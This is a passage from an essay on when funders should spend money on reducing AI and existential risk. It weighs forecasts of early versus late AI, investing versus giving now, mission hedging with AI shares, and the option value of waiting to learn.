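The first three medians multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely. These figures imply that early AI should get about a third as much work as late AI, but the researchers expected it to get a tenth as much.

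Strictly, the model should use the average of 1/r, which gives extra weight to the possibility that hardly anyone else works on the problem. If the total is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 units, another unit is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 20.

The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. In the second, work attracts more work. Anyone who adds 1% to all the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date, and under logarithmic returns that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. The size of the final total no longer matters. What counts is how large a share one unit is of the work done so far, h, so the ratio becomes

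v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work on the later problem is now worth about 50% more than work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt considers this model's assumptions unrealistic too, since interest in a problem doesn't grow exponentially forever. He meant the two models to err in opposite directions, and thinks the truth is somewhere between them.

Both results are very imprecise. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The result also depends on the logarithm. If the value of another unit fell with the square root of the total instead, having ten times the resources would count for a factor of only about 3.2, and the answer would drop from 3.3 to 1.04. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a follow-up project to estimate the ratios better, partly by looking at how people in the past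 expected to deal with coming challenges. The 2015 figures do support Cotton-Barratt's more modest conclusion that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity of either kind is therefore often better than a typical one of the other.

### The same calculation with 2026 forecasts

In 2015 almost everybody thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon, but fewer people think so now. In March 2026 Ord published his forecast for AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, with about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. The table below uses his figures and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with the panel's probability spread evenly within each of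 the periods given earlier. The other ratios are still the medians from 2015.

| Forecast | "Soon" means within | Probability, soon to later | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2015 | 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 20 years | 0.72 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Ord, 2026 | 20 years | At least 1.25 | At least 19 | At least 3.8 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5 years | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
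| Ord, 2026 | 5 years | At least 0.29 | At least 4.3 | At least 0.9 |

With the original 20-year limit, both models now support preparing for early AI. But few people in 2026 would call 2045 early. If "early" means within five years, the models mostly give conflicting results, much as they did in 2015. The AI Futures Project's much earlier dates would give higher ratios in every column.

The other medians are probably out of date too, and this matters more. In 2015 hardly anyone was preparing for AI to arrive soon, whereas large funders such as Coefficient Giving now plan around early dates. If people have done twice as much work with early arrival in mind as with late arrival, the 3 in the second model becomes 0.5. Even with the 20-year limit, the model would then favour later work using the panel's figures (0.36), and might do so using Ord's (at least 0.63).

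Ord thinks that professionals working on AI risk already hedge strongly against the danger arriving early, and may even be betting on it, while governments, academics and the rest of civil society hedge far too little. If he is right, a government that has barely started has the strongest reason to prepare early. A donor whose grantees all work to a two-year horizon has much less reason to fund more such work.

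### What kind of work to do early

Both models treat all work as the same. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that some kinds of work lose most of their value when done too early, while others are worth more when done early. Research on a specific danger loses the most value, because it is hard to see what a danger will look like long before it arrives.

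Changing a field's direction, which he calls course setting, is worth more the sooner it happens. If a field is training specialists but should be training generalists, correcting this now saves years of misdirected training. The same is true of self-improvement, by which he means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence, or an organisation that is less likely to collapse.

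Growing the movement can matter even more. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, since recruits recruit others until the most easily persuaded have joined. However, a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

Serial depth, the need to do some research in stages, is also a reason to start some direct work early. Ord is least sure about this reason. Examples from business suggest starting only a couple of years ahead, so they hardly justify starting decades ahead.

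He therefore recommended building up money, influence and supporters before doing much research on specific risks, because all three can go toward whatever turns out to matter. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns the subject academic respect or gives a movement something to form around. One commenter added that people who do concrete research learn things they would never learn from planning it.

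That advice assumed that most AI risk was decades away, and Cotton-Barratt adjusts it for the chance that the risk was closer. Growth takes too long to help if the danger comes soon, so preparing for early arrival mostly means direct work. It may even mean guessing what kind of AI will arrive and solving the problem only for that kind. Work aimed at late arrival is useful mainly for the further work it attracts, and he thinks funders should consider this when choosing what to support.

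*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. Because AI at the level of very skilled adults might arrive before 2030, the paper argues that developers need an "anytime" approach of safety measures they can put in place whenever necessary. It leaves out foundational research that could take many years, though it accepts that such research might eventually make AI safer. That limit is sensible for a company's emergency plan, but a funder who applied it to her whole budget would have only measures designed for an early arrival, even if the AI arrived late.

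The possibility that AI arrives early lowers the value of slow projects less than people tend to assume. If there is a one in five chance that AI arrives before a book has its effect in five years, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it has to do only 1.25 times as much good as a quick project to be equally worthwhile. If the chance is one in two, it has to do twice as much. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that founding a field or an institution might do ten or a hundred times as much good. He also accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. This increase is sometimes larger than the value a slow project loses from the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that somebody whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it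 about half the time.

For a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten, he recommends preparing for both. Only an evacuation plan can be ready within a year, but if the eruption comes later, a town with only that plan will have wasted years in which it could have built earthworks to divert the lava. An engineer can spend a career on the earthworks as long as somebody else is planning the evacuation. A large funder can pay for both, and a small one can look for whichever the others have neglected.

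### Does money achieve more if AI arrives later?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the idea that effort matters most in the early scenarios. It compares futures in which AI takes over all the research needed to improve AI by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares their leverage, meaning the good that money or work does if a given scenario happens, and leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

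If the danger arrives later, people have more time to accumulate money, trained staff and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, and the risk of an AI takeover would probably be lower, leaving less of it to remove. Under logarithmic returns, a funder whose resources grow only as fast as everybody else's has no more influence over the outcome in 2035 than in 2027.

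Forethought also asks how good the future would be if people did prevent a takeover, which Cotton-Barratt's models leave out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes permanent control, or if a pandemic or war ruins civilisation anyway. Two people separately estimated the chance of a near-best future, assuming no AI takeover:

| | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
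|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Second person | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

They rate the 2027 scenario lower mainly because a sudden leap in AI would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 scenario lower mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would probably have more influence by then. The future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research were automated by 2035 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

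These numbers are very uncertain. The two people's estimates of the level for 2027 differ almost fivefold, and the first person's published probabilities for 2045 multiply to 16%, not 14%. Forethought says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the 2027 scenario ahead. Adding the value of the future to Cotton-Barratt's first model as a fourth ratio would reduce the advantage of early work by about a quarter to a third. That is well worth including, but disagreement about any of the original ratios has a larger effect.

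Forethought gives separate advice for people and for money. It thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start immediately should probably focus on the earlier scenarios, where their skills are scarce and there is no time to train others. It advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, there will be too few people, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time left. If it is automated later and more gradually, funders might be able to pay for huge amounts of safety research by AI systems, without waiting to hire people. Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario for work that would improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in that scenario.

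Focusing on 2035 can mean spending money earlier. Building up AI safety research in China, for example, takes years and would matter most if AI arrives late, so a funder who wants it in place by 2035 has to start well before then. The advice is therefore compatible with Coefficient Giving's decision to spend faster.

She also has to weigh each scenario by its probability. If she thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, she should prepare for 2035 only if her money would do more than twice as much good there. Forethought published its note in January 2026, ten months before METR's findings at Anthropic moved some forecasts much earlier.

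### Preparing too little and preparing too much

A simpler argument for early preparation compares the consequences of preparing too late with those of preparing too early. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the result could be a disaster, whereas if people prepare and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they have only paid for evaluation teams and technical training sooner than necessary. Sarma and colleagues present both this argument and the case against relying on it in their RAND report.

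Preparing too early also has drawbacks, which are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Hasty regulation can favour large companies over small ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues think people give these drawbacks too little weight because they are spread out and delayed, while an AI disaster is easy to imagine and to blame on somebody.

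Cotton-Barratt sees a bias in the other direction. Somebody who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will usually look foolish afterwards, when everyone can see that it was never going to happen. Ord warns against choosing the plan one would regret least, since feeling like a "chump" doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Both also see a danger in sounding too confident that AI is coming soon, because the public may stop listening if it doesn't arrive.

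Without probabilities, the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, as Sarma and colleagues point out, because people can defend each further safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. A funder can't use the argument in that form to decide when to stop, or whether to spend the next dollar on AI, pandemics or nuclear war, since all of them could be disastrous.

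Preparing early is worthwhile if the chance that AI arrives early, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avert, exceeds the cost of preparing too soon. Suppose preparation would avert a loss of $10 billion. Evaluation teams that would waste $100 million if AI arrives late are worth funding if early arrival is more than 1% likely. A regulation that costs the economy $5 billion is worthwhile only if early arrival is more than 50% likely. If the possible loss is human extinction, almost any measure passes this test, so a funder has to compare measures with one another. When two measures reduce the chance of the same catastrophe, its size doesn't affect the comparison, and the better measure is the one that removes more risk per dollar.

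Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful no matter when AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI is coming soon, and they want governments to say so openly and reconsider the requirements as evidence accumulates.

They still apply the argument from unequal costs to security. They argue that governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when preparing to detect dangerous capabilities, because being caught unprepared would cost far more than building evaluations too early. The argument is strongest here because evaluation is cheap compared with the damage it might prevent, keeps most of its value if AI is late, and has to exist before a dangerous model does. They defend spending on better forecasts less carefully, asserting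 that unnecessary forecasting infrastructure would cost far less than neglecting it, without estimating either cost.

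## Investing the money and spending it later

A funder who pays for preparation today gives up whatever the money would have earned. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 3.4-fold in 25 years, so waiting reduces risk more if a dollar spent then is more than about 30% as effective at reducing risk as a dollar spent now. Over two years, the fund grows by only 10%. Coefficient Giving, which thinks money is worth more today than in two years, is right to hurry if waiting would make each dollar more than about 9% less effective.

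Several risks reduce the gain from investing. A catastrophe may happen before the money is spent, the fund may collapse or its trustees may divert it, the work may become more expensive, and other funders may take the best opportunities. The table applies these deductions one after another, using illustrative rates and the logarithmic returns described earlier.

| Deduction over 25 years | Value of a saved dollar, if a dollar spent today is worth 1 |
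|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
| 0.2% yearly chance of existential catastrophe | 3.2 |
| 1% yearly chance that the fund is lost or diverted | 2.5 |
| Costs rise 2% a year faster than general prices | 1.5 |
| Others double the total spent on the problem | 0.8 |

Together the deductions reverse the answer, though none does so alone. The deduction for catastrophe is the smallest. For the reason given earlier, it disappears if the hazard is constant, protection is temporary and the funder cares only about reaching the distant future.

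The cost of reducing risk tends to grow with the economy because it consists largely of wages, so the relevant figure is the return on investment minus economic growth. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, calculates that a fund earning 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return were one percentage point above the world's growth rate, the fund would grow only sevenfold relative to the world economy.

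The last deduction could be much larger for AI. In the table, total spending takes 25 years to double, but Coefficient Giving doubled its annual grants for AI safety between 2024 and 2025.

### Investing to buy lasting protection

A funder who wants lasting protection loses more by waiting. In 2020 the independent researcher Michael Dickens built several models of this choice. In the simplest, a funder spends her whole budget either now or in a hundred years, and x units of spending permanently lower the yearly hazard from h to

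h/(1 + x)

The first unit of spending halves the hazard from its starting level, h. Halving it again takes two more units, and halving it a third time takes another four. But humanity's expected future lasts about one divided by the hazard, so after x units it is proportional to 1 + x. Each unit therefore adds the same number of expected years, even though it removes less risk than the one before. Invested money grows at the rate of return, while the chance that humanity won't survive to spend it accumulates at the rate h. To a close approximation, waiting is better than spending now whenever the rate of return is higher than h.

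For example, suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year and the funder has exactly enough to halve it. If she spends now, the expected future doubles from 500 years to 1,000. If she invests at 5% for a century, she has an 82% chance of being able to spend 131 times as much, and the expected future is about 54,000 years. Dickens averaged a collection of published risk estimates and got 0.23% a year. The highest was 0.71%, still far below ordinary investment returns, so in this model waiting is almost always better.

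That conclusion depends on the very generous assumption that later spending can permanently reduce the hazard, in the example to about one in 66,000 a year. Under the model, there is also never a reason to stop waiting, because if the return is higher than the hazard this century, it will be next century too.

Dickens then assumed that governments and others will spend a large sum on the problem in a hundred years. The table shows the real return above which a funder with $1 billion would do better to wait, if the hazard starts at 0.2%.

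| Outside spending in 100 years | If halving the hazard costs $10 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| $10 billion | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| $1 trillion | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| $10 trillion | 8.0% | 3.1% |

If the world survives until the outside money arrives, that money makes its future much longer, so surviving the first century becomes more valuable. A time of perils has the same effect. With a 5% return, $1 trillion of outside spending is enough to favour giving now if reducing risk is cheap. If reducing risk is expensive, the outside spending has to be nearly $100 trillion. Dickens leaned weakly towards waiting in this version, but had not studied the cost of reducing risk or the likely outside spending in much depth.

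Temporary protection can also reverse the result. If spending lowers the risk for only a century, it can at most eliminate that century's risk, so a fund that could already nearly do so gains little from growing further. In one of Dickens's examples, giving now is better at any interest rate once the budget exceeds 2.7 times the cost of halving the risk. It may still be better to let a much smaller fund grow first. A master's thesis, *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, reaches a similar result for protection that lasts only as long as the spending. The best plan is to spend nothing until the fund passes a threshold, and then to spend more each year. According to the thesis, assuming such short-lived protection probably makes waiting look better than it is.

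Growth in the number of people working on the problem is another reason to spend early, but only if it keeps compounding. If each donation attracts others for a fixed period, early and late donations get the same boost, so the comparison hardly changes. If the growth continues indefinitely and outpaces the return on investment, giving now is clearly better. Dickens's numerical results suggested that growth of more than 1% a year might usually be enough, though he did not fully trust the program that produced them.

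His overall view, held with little confidence, was that donors should spread their spending over time and probably spend at a fairly high rate, because some protection lasts a long time and spending attracts more spending. This view is still a more useful guide than his simplest model, whose answer reverses under several realistic changes.

### When other funders are less patient

Dickens treated outside spending as fixed, but other funders may change their plans when they see a large fund waiting to be spent. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) analyses two funders who pay for the same public good and differ only in how heavily they discount the future. The benefit in each year depends on their combined spending that year, with diminishing returns.

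The patient funder thinks the impatient funder is spending too much now, so she saves her own money rather than add it to the years that are already best funded. The impatient funder knows that someone else will pay for the later years, so she has no reason to save for them. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient funder spends nothing until then. Even a slight difference in their discount rates produces this split.

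When the benefit rises with the logarithm of spending, the patient funder takes over after

t* = ln[1 + (Bᵢδᵢ/Bₚδₚ) × exp(δₚ/δᵢ − 1)] / δᵢ

years. Here B is each funder's starting budget, δ is her discount rate, and i and p stand for impatient and patient. If the budgets are equal and the rates are 3% and 0.5%, the patient funder waits 43 years. If she has only a tenth as much money as the other, she waits 110.

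An impatient funder working alone would spend 3% of her fund every year. In the example with equal budgets, she starts at about 4.2% and spends a growing share until nothing is left. Her money would last 65 years if the two funders had to commit to their plans simultaneously, but she can safely spend it in 43 because the patient funder will fund the good once her money is gone. Trammell calls this the impatient side's first-mover advantage. Total spending drops by more than half on the day the patient funder takes over, which the patient funder would have liked to avoid.

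These waits can outlast most institutions. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' forum post *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell roughly estimated a wait of about fifty years if a perfectly patient donor and a typically impatient one start with equal funds. A donor who wanted to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years, until the fund was a large fraction of the world's wealth. He added that the fund would probably never get that far, but that waiting was still the best policy in expectation.

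Not every emergency would be a reason to start spending, either. According to the introduction to the same post, Trammell thought Covid-19 was probably not the moment for patient donors to spend more, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay.

Laws that force funds to spend can therefore greatly reduce the value of a patient donor's money. American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell finds that a patient funder with a very small share of a field's money would give up almost her entire budget to escape such a rule, because most of her money's value comes from spending it after the other funders have spent theirs.

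The funders could instead agree on a schedule that both prefer to the sharp split, and each could enforce it by threatening to go back to acting alone. An impatient funder would also spend more slowly if she couldn't borrow against future donations or doubted that the patient fund would ever pay out, and the patient funder might then start spending sooner.

It is also unclear how impatient the funders of existential risk reduction are. Dickens suggested that patient donors might already provide most of the money aimed specifically at preventing extinction. In that case nobody else is overspending, and patient donors should spend at the rate that is best for the whole field. Trammell's argument applies better to pandemic preparedness, where governments pay for much of the work and tend to neglect dangers more than a few years away.

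A patient outlook doesn't by itself settle when to give. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* points out that locking money away could mean missing excellent opportunities that need cash quickly, if any arise in the coming century. Still, the post says that somebody who fully accepted the patient view would probably cut the effective altruism movement's current spending back to the best opportunities.

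### Is this an unusually good time to spend?

Investment returns matter less if money can do far more good today than it will later. MacAskill defines the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good that a unit of direct spending can do then. He argues that people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live.

MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption discussed earlier, which treats us as random members of humanity. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second figure to 10% would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are among them as if we are not. By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about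 3. The case that AI or engineered viruses make this the decisive period rests on informal arguments, and MacAskill thinks those arguments are more likely to contain a mistake than to be right.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this calculation assumes humanity will survive, while people who call our time decisive usually mean that humanity might not get through it. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the right prior is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Futures with few people contribute most to the average of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last, the prior is at least one in 77,000, about 13 trillion times MacAskill's smaller figure.

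One in 77,000 is still a low probability, but only because the question is about a million people out of the billions now alive. But a funder is choosing between generations, and if there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that no later one will be more influential. Mogensen's objection therefore greatly weakens the argument from priors, at least for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is substantial.

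MacAskill also expects later people to spend money better than we can, because knowledge is still growing. Well-educated Europeans in 1600 believed that piles of straw generated mice and that slavery was part of the natural order. They would have done more good by passing their money to us than by spending it on their own priorities. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the idea of nuclear winter, and hardly any philosophers were working on how to value future populations.

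Mogensen objects that the trend shows only that direct spending has become more effective. Investing may have become more effective too, and if the two had improved equally throughout history, the trend would give no reason to save. The distinction between investing and direct spending is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, yet seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending. If a reformer in 1600 helped to shape the beliefs of everyone since, how influential she was depends heavily on whether her work counts as investment or direct spending.

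MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast must be temporary. While it lasts, humanity is also discovering potentially decisive technologies unusually quickly. He thinks this makes the next few centuries special, but doesn't make the present more important than the rest of them.

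His case is a good reason to distrust anybody who is certain that everything depends on this decade. It is much less helpful for choosing between spending in 2027 and 2037, where forecasts of particular technologies are better evidence than the number of people who may one day live in the galaxy. Waiting can also be the better choice even if today is the more influential time. With a 5% annual return, a funder could be sure that a dollar does twice as much good today as in 25 years and still do better to invest it.

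### The objections of December 2025

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) renews the case against patience, using examples from global poverty. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and shares earn 7% a year. She could invest the money for a century and give poor people $8.68 trillion in 2126. If she gave them the $10 billion now instead, they could buy the same shares and have the same amount in 2126. Bouchard sees no way the recipients gain from the donor holding the money. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, that is probably because spending it helps them more.

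Bouchard's other main argument is that saving a life may become more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million lives today. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the investment. With a little less economic growth, investing first would save more lives, and Bouchard accepts that the comparison is very sensitive to its assumptions.

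*A simple case for patient philanthropy* uses a model in which an extra dollar is worth less to people as their consumption grows, and finds that current conditions favour investing. In such a model, the case for investing depends mainly on whether the investment grows faster than the recipients' consumption.

Trammell replied under Bouchard's post that people discount their own futures and care imperfectly about their descendants. A donor who values every generation equally should therefore be more patient than today's recipients would want. He added that his argument doesn't require a wait of exactly a hundred years and allows for a substantial yearly risk of losing the fund.

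Another commenter described a donor with $1 million for a cause that almost nobody else supports. If the donor spent the money today, it would run out before the new field could attract other funding. If she invested it at 7% for fifty years, it would grow to $29.4 million, which might keep the field going until others joined. Bouchard replied to such examples that somebody has to do the early work, and that a donor who waits for others to do it only makes her own results look better.

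Bouchard also doubts that a fund could stick to its purpose for a century, fears the power very large foundations would gain, and cites Thorstad's view that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. "Illegal" is too strong for the United States, where a foundation that earned 7% and paid out the required 5% would still grow by about 2% a year. But the concern about power applies to any plan that relies on accumulating a large share of the world's wealth. Voters and governments might well take the money before the fund could use it.

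The objections about rising costs and whether institutions will last apply fully to existential risk. The argument about recipients' preferences mostly doesn't, because nobody can give the money directly to people in 2126 whose existence depends on preventing a catastrophe.

### The future price of risk reduction

Uncertainty about future risk affects whether to spend now or invest and spend later, because the price of reducing risk depends on how high the risk is. This price is the cost, in a given year, of removing a fixed amount of risk. If a given sum always cuts risk by the same proportion, the price is lower when risk is higher. The price rises with wages and with the amount others have already spent.

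Suppose that in 25 years the hazard is equally likely to be three times today's level or a third of it. A dollar spent then would remove either three times as much risk as a dollar spent today or a third as much, which averages 1.67 times as much. If investments grow 3.4-fold by then, a dollar saved today is worth 5.7 times as much as one spent now. A funder who used the average price of removing risk would underestimate this. The price would be either a third of today's or three times as high, which averages 1.67 times today's price. She would therefore expect a later dollar to remove 60% as much risk as a dollar today, and a saved dollar to be worth only 2.0 times as much as one spent now.

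Uncertainty about the trend favours waiting in this example because a tripling of the hazard adds more risk than a fall to a third removes, so the expected hazard rises. This would not be so if the hazard were equally likely to rise or fall by the same number of percentage points. A later dollar would then remove as much risk on average as a dollar today, and only investment growth would favour waiting. Waiting looks even worse if the danger might arrive and pass within the 25 years.

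*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies a general version of the problem in which the cost of a public good, the interest rate and the discount rate can all change, and the changes can be correlated. These correlations matter because a fund could earn unusually high or low returns in the futures where protection is cheapest.

### Assets that pay more when danger rises

If R is the growth of the fund and v is the amount of risk that a later dollar removes, the expected value of a saved dollar is

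E(Rv) = E(R) × E(v) + Cov(R, v)

The covariance is positive if the fund tends to do well when money is most useful. A funder might therefore buy shares in AI companies, expecting rapid AI progress to raise both the share price and the danger from AI. People sometimes call this strategy mission hedging.

Suppose that AI shares grow sixfold in the future where the hazard triples and shrink to 0.8 times their starting value in the one where it falls to a third. Their average growth is 3.4-fold, the same as for an ordinary fund. But a dollar invested in them is worth 9.1 times as much as a dollar spent today, compared with 5.7 times for the ordinary fund, a gain of about 60%. If the shares' returns in the two futures were swapped, the figure would be only 2.2.

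The correlation could be positive or negative. Shares in AI companies would probably do well if progress were fast and investors expected profits. But the shares could collapse in a war over Taiwan, which would probably also raise the nuclear danger. A portfolio that hedges one threat may therefore lose money when another gets worse.

A deeper problem is that many potential donors already own the same assets. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate most of their wealth, and an AI boom would give them and their employees far more to donate. If the boom tripled the hazard but the money available for safety grew tenfold, an extra dollar would remove slightly less risk in the dangerous future than in the safe one, and the advantage of holding AI shares would disappear. A donor outside the industry might do better with assets that pay off when AI remains dangerous but AI investors have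 lost money.

The hedge could also fail because of timing. The funder has to sell her shares and spend the proceeds while people can still use the money, and Forethought doubts that anybody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars if AI research is automated by 2027. Governments might also restrict trading or take control of the companies just as the danger became obvious.

If a funder's investments grow when AI companies prosper, she has a financial reason to oppose regulation that would slow them down, and other people have a reason to distrust her grants. Buying existing shares probably does little to help the companies raise money, but investing directly in a young company can help more, which would add to the danger the fund was meant to reduce.

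How much investment risk a funder should accept depends on how large her fund is relative to the problem. Dickens found that, when protection is temporary, a funder whose whole budget would barely reduce the risk should be almost indifferent to volatility and aim for the highest expected return. A funder whose budget could reduce the risk greatly should be about as cautious as an ordinary investor, because her second billion would achieve much less than her first. A small donor still has to consider what other donors own before she puts her savings into AI shares, because her extra dollars achieve less when those donors give heavily.

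## Waiting in order to learn

A funder who keeps her money invested may also learn which use of it would do the most good. The gain from keeping a choice open until she knows more is called option value. Economists developed the theory for decisions about land and factories, and it needs some changes to apply to catastrophes that could happen while people wait.

### Why an open choice has value

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Claude Henry, who published a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of land that somebody can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and only time will show whether the land is worth more developed or preserved. Let D and P be those two later values.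 An owner who settles everything today can do no better than choose the use with the higher average value. One who leaves the land alone for now can choose whichever use turns out to be better. The difference is the option value:

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. The option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have ignored it by using averages.

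In a 1994 book on business investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply similar reasoning to a factory whose cost is sunk, meaning the firm can never get it back. Suppose the factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 forever, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building today is worth $100 on average after subtracting the factory's cost, so building passes the usual test. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $295 on average. Waiting leaves the firm about $9 worse off if the price rises and $400 better off if it falls.

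Fisher shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something and can still act on it. A funder can't take back a grant she has made, so she may gain by waiting for useful information. However, the OECD points out that a policy's benefits can be irreversible as well as its costs. If a catastrophe happens while the funder waits, no later grant can undo it.

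### When the damage is permanent too

Climate economists have long argued about whether irreversible damage or irreversible investment matters more. As Kolstad (1996) explains in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, society may want to emit less today in case the damage turns out to be severe and permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste.

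Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, finds that greater uncertainty favours waiting. In one of his models, society adopts a costly, permanent policy once the harm from each ton of pollution reaches a certain level, and uncertainty raises that level. For example, if the discount rate is 4% and the harm fluctuates by about 20% a year without any trend, uncertainty doubles the level. In one simulation without uncertainty, emissions fall at once from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000, but the first cut should be smaller the more uncertain the future harm is.

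Waiting does well in these models because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while waiting another month adds only a month of emissions. Pindyck accepts that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme. His reasoning also applies much better to gradual damage than to extinction, which could happen during that month.

Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, consider a catastrophe that destroys all future welfare. Waiting to learn whether it has happened has no option value, because nobody can change course afterwards. They find that permanent greenhouse gases affect the best level of emissions more than sunk equipment does. But their model leaves out learning before the catastrophe, so it can't show whether a funder should wait for an earlier warning.

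Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether people should take more care today if they expect science to improve. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on how much has built up. Better science lets them adjust their later consumption to the danger, so they have less reason to be careful now. But they will also react more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future more variable and gives them a reason to be more careful now.

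In the cases they can settle, the second effect is stronger only if people's "prudence", which measures how much extra they save when their future becomes more uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. This usually means that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, must be less than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's γ of 1.5 would not meet this condition. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, better information cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4 if people can remove the toxic stock later, and to less than 2 if they can't. With γ at 2 and a removable stock, better information raises today's consumption.

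Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that option value alone is a weak economic basis for precaution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that irreversibility justifies keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognised, though not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Neither kind of irreversibility always outweighs the other, so a funder has to compare what she would learn by waiting with what she would lose.

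### How much delay is worth accepting

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a threat is rising. A programme against it averts 1 unit of risk if it is rising and 0.1 if it isn't, while another use of the money averts 0.3 units either way. A funder who has to choose today should pay for the programme, which averts 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 units on average. If she could first learn whether the threat is rising, she would pay for the programme if it is and the other use if it isn't, which would avert 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 units on average.

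The option value is therefore 0.14 units. If delay makes both uses less effective by the same proportion, waiting is better if they lose less than about 27% of their effect over ten years, or about 3% a year, after allowing for investment returns.

But delay may reduce only the programme's effect, because some of the harm it was meant to prevent will happen during the wait. Waiting is then better if the programme loses less than 47% of its effect. If half of the harm it could prevent would happen before the funder learned the answer, she should act now.

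Most signals are also imperfect. In the next table, accuracy is the chance that the signal is right, and this chance is the same whether or not the threat is rising.

| Accuracy of the signal | Units averted by learning first, before any loss from delay | Largest acceptable loss if delay harms both uses | If it harms only the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | 27% | 47% |
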